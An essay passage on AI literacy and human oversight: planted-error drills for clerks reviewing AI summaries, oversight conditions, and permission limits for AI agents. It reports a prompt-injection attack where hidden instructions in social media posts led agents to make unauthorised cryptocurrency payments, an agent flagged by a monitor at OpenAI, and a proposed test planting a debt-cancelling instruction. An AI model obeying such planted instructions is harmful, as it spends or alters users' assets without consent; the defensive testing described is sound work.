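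The American audit found administrative failures too. Airports' records of the projected-threat tests were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hadn't analysed them nationally. The TSA also ran two covert-testing programmes, in which people tried to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from one of them were unreliable and had probably overstated screeners' performance. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. A regulator that relied on employers' own error-catching scores would need a similar outside check.

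Clinical laboratories are another precedent. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American rules require them to process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory doesn't, and laboratories that don't comply face sanctions. The penalty falls on the organisation, which also controls the equipment, staffing and workload.

### Forty planted errors in ten weeks

Suppose the electricity clerk reviews 200 AI summaries a week, and the company plants errors in 2% of them. That makes four a week, or 40 in ten weeks. If the clerk catches 20, the estimated catch rate is 50%, and the usual margin of error is

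1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.155

So the clerk's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 384 planted errors, or nearly two years. Pooling all forty clerks would produce 1,600 results in ten weeks and a margin of about 2.5 points.

Results by type of error may be more useful than the average:

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Catch rate |
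|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meter reading | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Important detail left out | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 20 | 50% |

This clerk checks the numbers but doesn't read the letters. If most of the clerks do the same, another course on how AI works is unlikely to help. The company could have them read certain letters in full, or run a simple search of the letters for words such as "dialysis" before anyone approves a disconnection.

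The company also has to count false alarms, as Gan and Gan recommend. Someone would check a sample of the other 1,960 summaries to see how many good ones the clerk had rejected.

Planted errors must also never reach a customer. The safest way is to put them into copies of old letters with changed dates, so nothing the clerk decides takes effect. If the company alters the summary of a live letter instead, the software has to stop the resulting bill or disconnection and restore the correct summary every time. Hunter and colleagues would also let doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and never run them on live systems in settings such as nuclear command.

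If the company uses old letters, the main expense is the clerks' time. At three minutes per letter, 40 extra letters take each clerk two hours, or €60 at €30 an hour. If ten clerks share each planted error, the company needs 160 errors. Writing them at five minutes each adds about €10 per clerk. The total is €70 per clerk, compared with €55 for the cheap certificate course. This excludes the software changes, which could be the largest expense for a small firm. An agency with eight employees could instead insert a few false claims into draft advertisements by hand.

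Planting fewer errors would be less intrusive but much slower. At one in a thousand, the rate in the example of the doctor's emails, the clerk would meet a planted error every five weeks and would need almost four years to meet 40 of them. A higher rate may also help by reminding clerks to look for errors, in line with what Bahner and colleagues found about training with failures. If the AI makes only one real error in a thousand summaries, planting errors in 2% of them gives clerks about four reminders a week. But the score then describes clerks who are used to meeting errors, and their catch rate could fall if the company stopped planting them.

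Employees may reasonably resent this monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues support planted errors but call the monitoring workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Staff might also try to game their scores. Hunter and colleagues worry that people may feel they could be tricked at any moment, grow too suspicious of good advice, or switch to AI tools that the employer can't see. They recommend explaining the purpose of each drill afterward.

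An employer should probably also announce the programme in advance, without saying which cases are false, and publish team results rather than individual ones. People who know about the tests will be more careful, so the scores will be somewhat too high. That seems acceptable if the alternative is a workforce that sees the AI tool as a trap.

A regulator could then require a company to show that its staff as a whole catch a reasonable share of serious errors without rejecting too much sound output. The company could choose how to meet that requirement, such as by training people, slowing the work down or buying a better tool.

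### What a competent overseer still needs

A person can be good at finding errors and still be unable to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out five conditions for effective oversight. Applied to the bank's loan officer, who faces a score based on a very short credit history, they look like this:

| Condition | What the loan officer needs | Can training provide it? |
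|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The reasons for the score and the proof of salary abroad | No |
| The overseer notices it | A clear screen and enough time to read it | Partly |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Knowledge of when a short credit history makes a score unreliable | Largely |
| The overseer is able to act | Skill, willingness and authority to override | Skill, and perhaps some willingness |
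| The intervention is workable | A way to override that doesn't take all afternoon | No |

Training is most useful for the third condition, so a law that requires only training leaves most of the conditions in the table up to the employer. Article 26(2) will go further for high-risk systems by requiring competence, authority and support as well as training, but it doesn't specify how to verify them.

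Researchers from several disciplines developed the framework in a seminar. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it was practical, but didn't measure whether it prevented harm. In the hiring example, they found that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and each might have left the checking to the other. Adding a second reviewer can therefore weaken oversight if nobody specifies who does what.

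Mitchell and colleagues offer more specific measures for employers, including compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and having staff do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills. Employers should also drop targets that reward fast approval, and the person who approves an output shouldn't benefit from its approval. The loan officer might otherwise have to choose between a careful decision and a bonus for the number of loans granted. Several of these measures, such as breaks, work even when reviewers are too tired to notice that their attention has slipped. They are also easier to inspect than attention, although an employer could adopt all of them and still have reviewers who miss errors.

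Stopping an AI system can take longer than noticing a problem with it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Teaching the reviewer to recognise trouble sooner could have saved very little of that time. To find out whether its overseers can act, an employer has to test how long they take to stop the system, as well as whether they spot the error.

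### When the AI acts instead of answering

Most AI literacy courses assume that people read an AI's output and then decide what to do. But if the electricity company replaced its summarising tool with an AI agent, the agent could read the letter, enter the meter reading, send the bill and book a disconnection before the clerk saw anything.

Nama (2026), in *Agentic Literacy Debt*, argues that this breaks three assumptions behind current teaching. People may not see what the AI did, may not be able to undo it, and may not be in control while it happens. The "debt" is the gap that grows as organisations deploy agents faster than people learn to govern them, and Nama argues that users, patients and other citizens pay for it. To close it, people would need to learn:

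- what authority they are giving an agent;
- how to monitor and limit it;
- who is responsible when it does harm;
- how outsiders can manipulate it through the material it reads;
- when they are dealing with an agent instead of a person;
- how far to trust it.

Setting limits is the most practical of these. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four parts, which would make a reasonable lesson plan. For the electricity company's agent, the limits might be:

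- **Data access:** it may read customers' letters but not staff records.
- **Inference:** it may flag a letter that mentions medical equipment, but may not guess at customers' health from their electricity use.
- **Tools:** it may use the billing system but not the company's bank account.
- **Actions:** it may send a bill if the reading is within 10% of the expected figure, but may never disconnect anyone.

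If the expected reading is 4,100, a false reading of 4,700 would now go to the clerk automatically. If 12 of the week's 200 letters fall outside the limits, the clerk can give those 12 proper attention. Requiring approval of all 200 might be no safer, because Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop looking at what they approve.

Nama's own examples are strong evidence that improving agents' default settings matters more than teaching users more. In one attack, criminals hid instructions in public social media posts, and people's agents read the posts and made cryptocurrency payments that their owners hadn't authorised. The victims never saw the instructions and had done nothing wrong by the standards of current AI literacy. An agent that asked by default before paying a new recipient would probably have protected many of them, whether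 or not they had heard of the attack.

Skill is also of little use if the product offers no choice. Nama reports that people typically grant an agent access to their email or bank account by pressing a single "Allow" button, with no way to limit that access. Nama accepts that education alone can't solve the problem and calls on engineers to treat default settings as a way of teaching literacy. The paper is a conceptual argument and describes its evidence as illustrative, so it doesn't show how much harm better-informed users would avoid. Its claim that existing frameworks ignore delegation is also a little too strong, since the European school framework covers which steps of a task to give to AI.

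But a default can't account for everything a particular user knows. The maker of a general-purpose agent doesn't know that some of the electricity company's customers depend on dialysis machines. A very strict default can also backfire, because people who get too many approval requests approve them without reading or turn the protection off. Someone at the electricity company has to understand the work well enough to choose the limits, and that person's decision then applies to every letter the agent handles.

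A literacy rule for AI agents should therefore concentrate on the few people who set the agents' permissions. At the electricity company, that might be two managers, who would need far more than a 90-minute course. The forty clerks would mainly need to know what the agent may do, how to stop it and whom to tell. Home users usually have no such manager, so they depend even more on the settings the maker chose.

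The company can use planted errors here too. It could add a letter to a test account with a hidden instruction to cancel a debt, then check whether the agent obeys, whether the limits block the cancellation and whether anyone notices.
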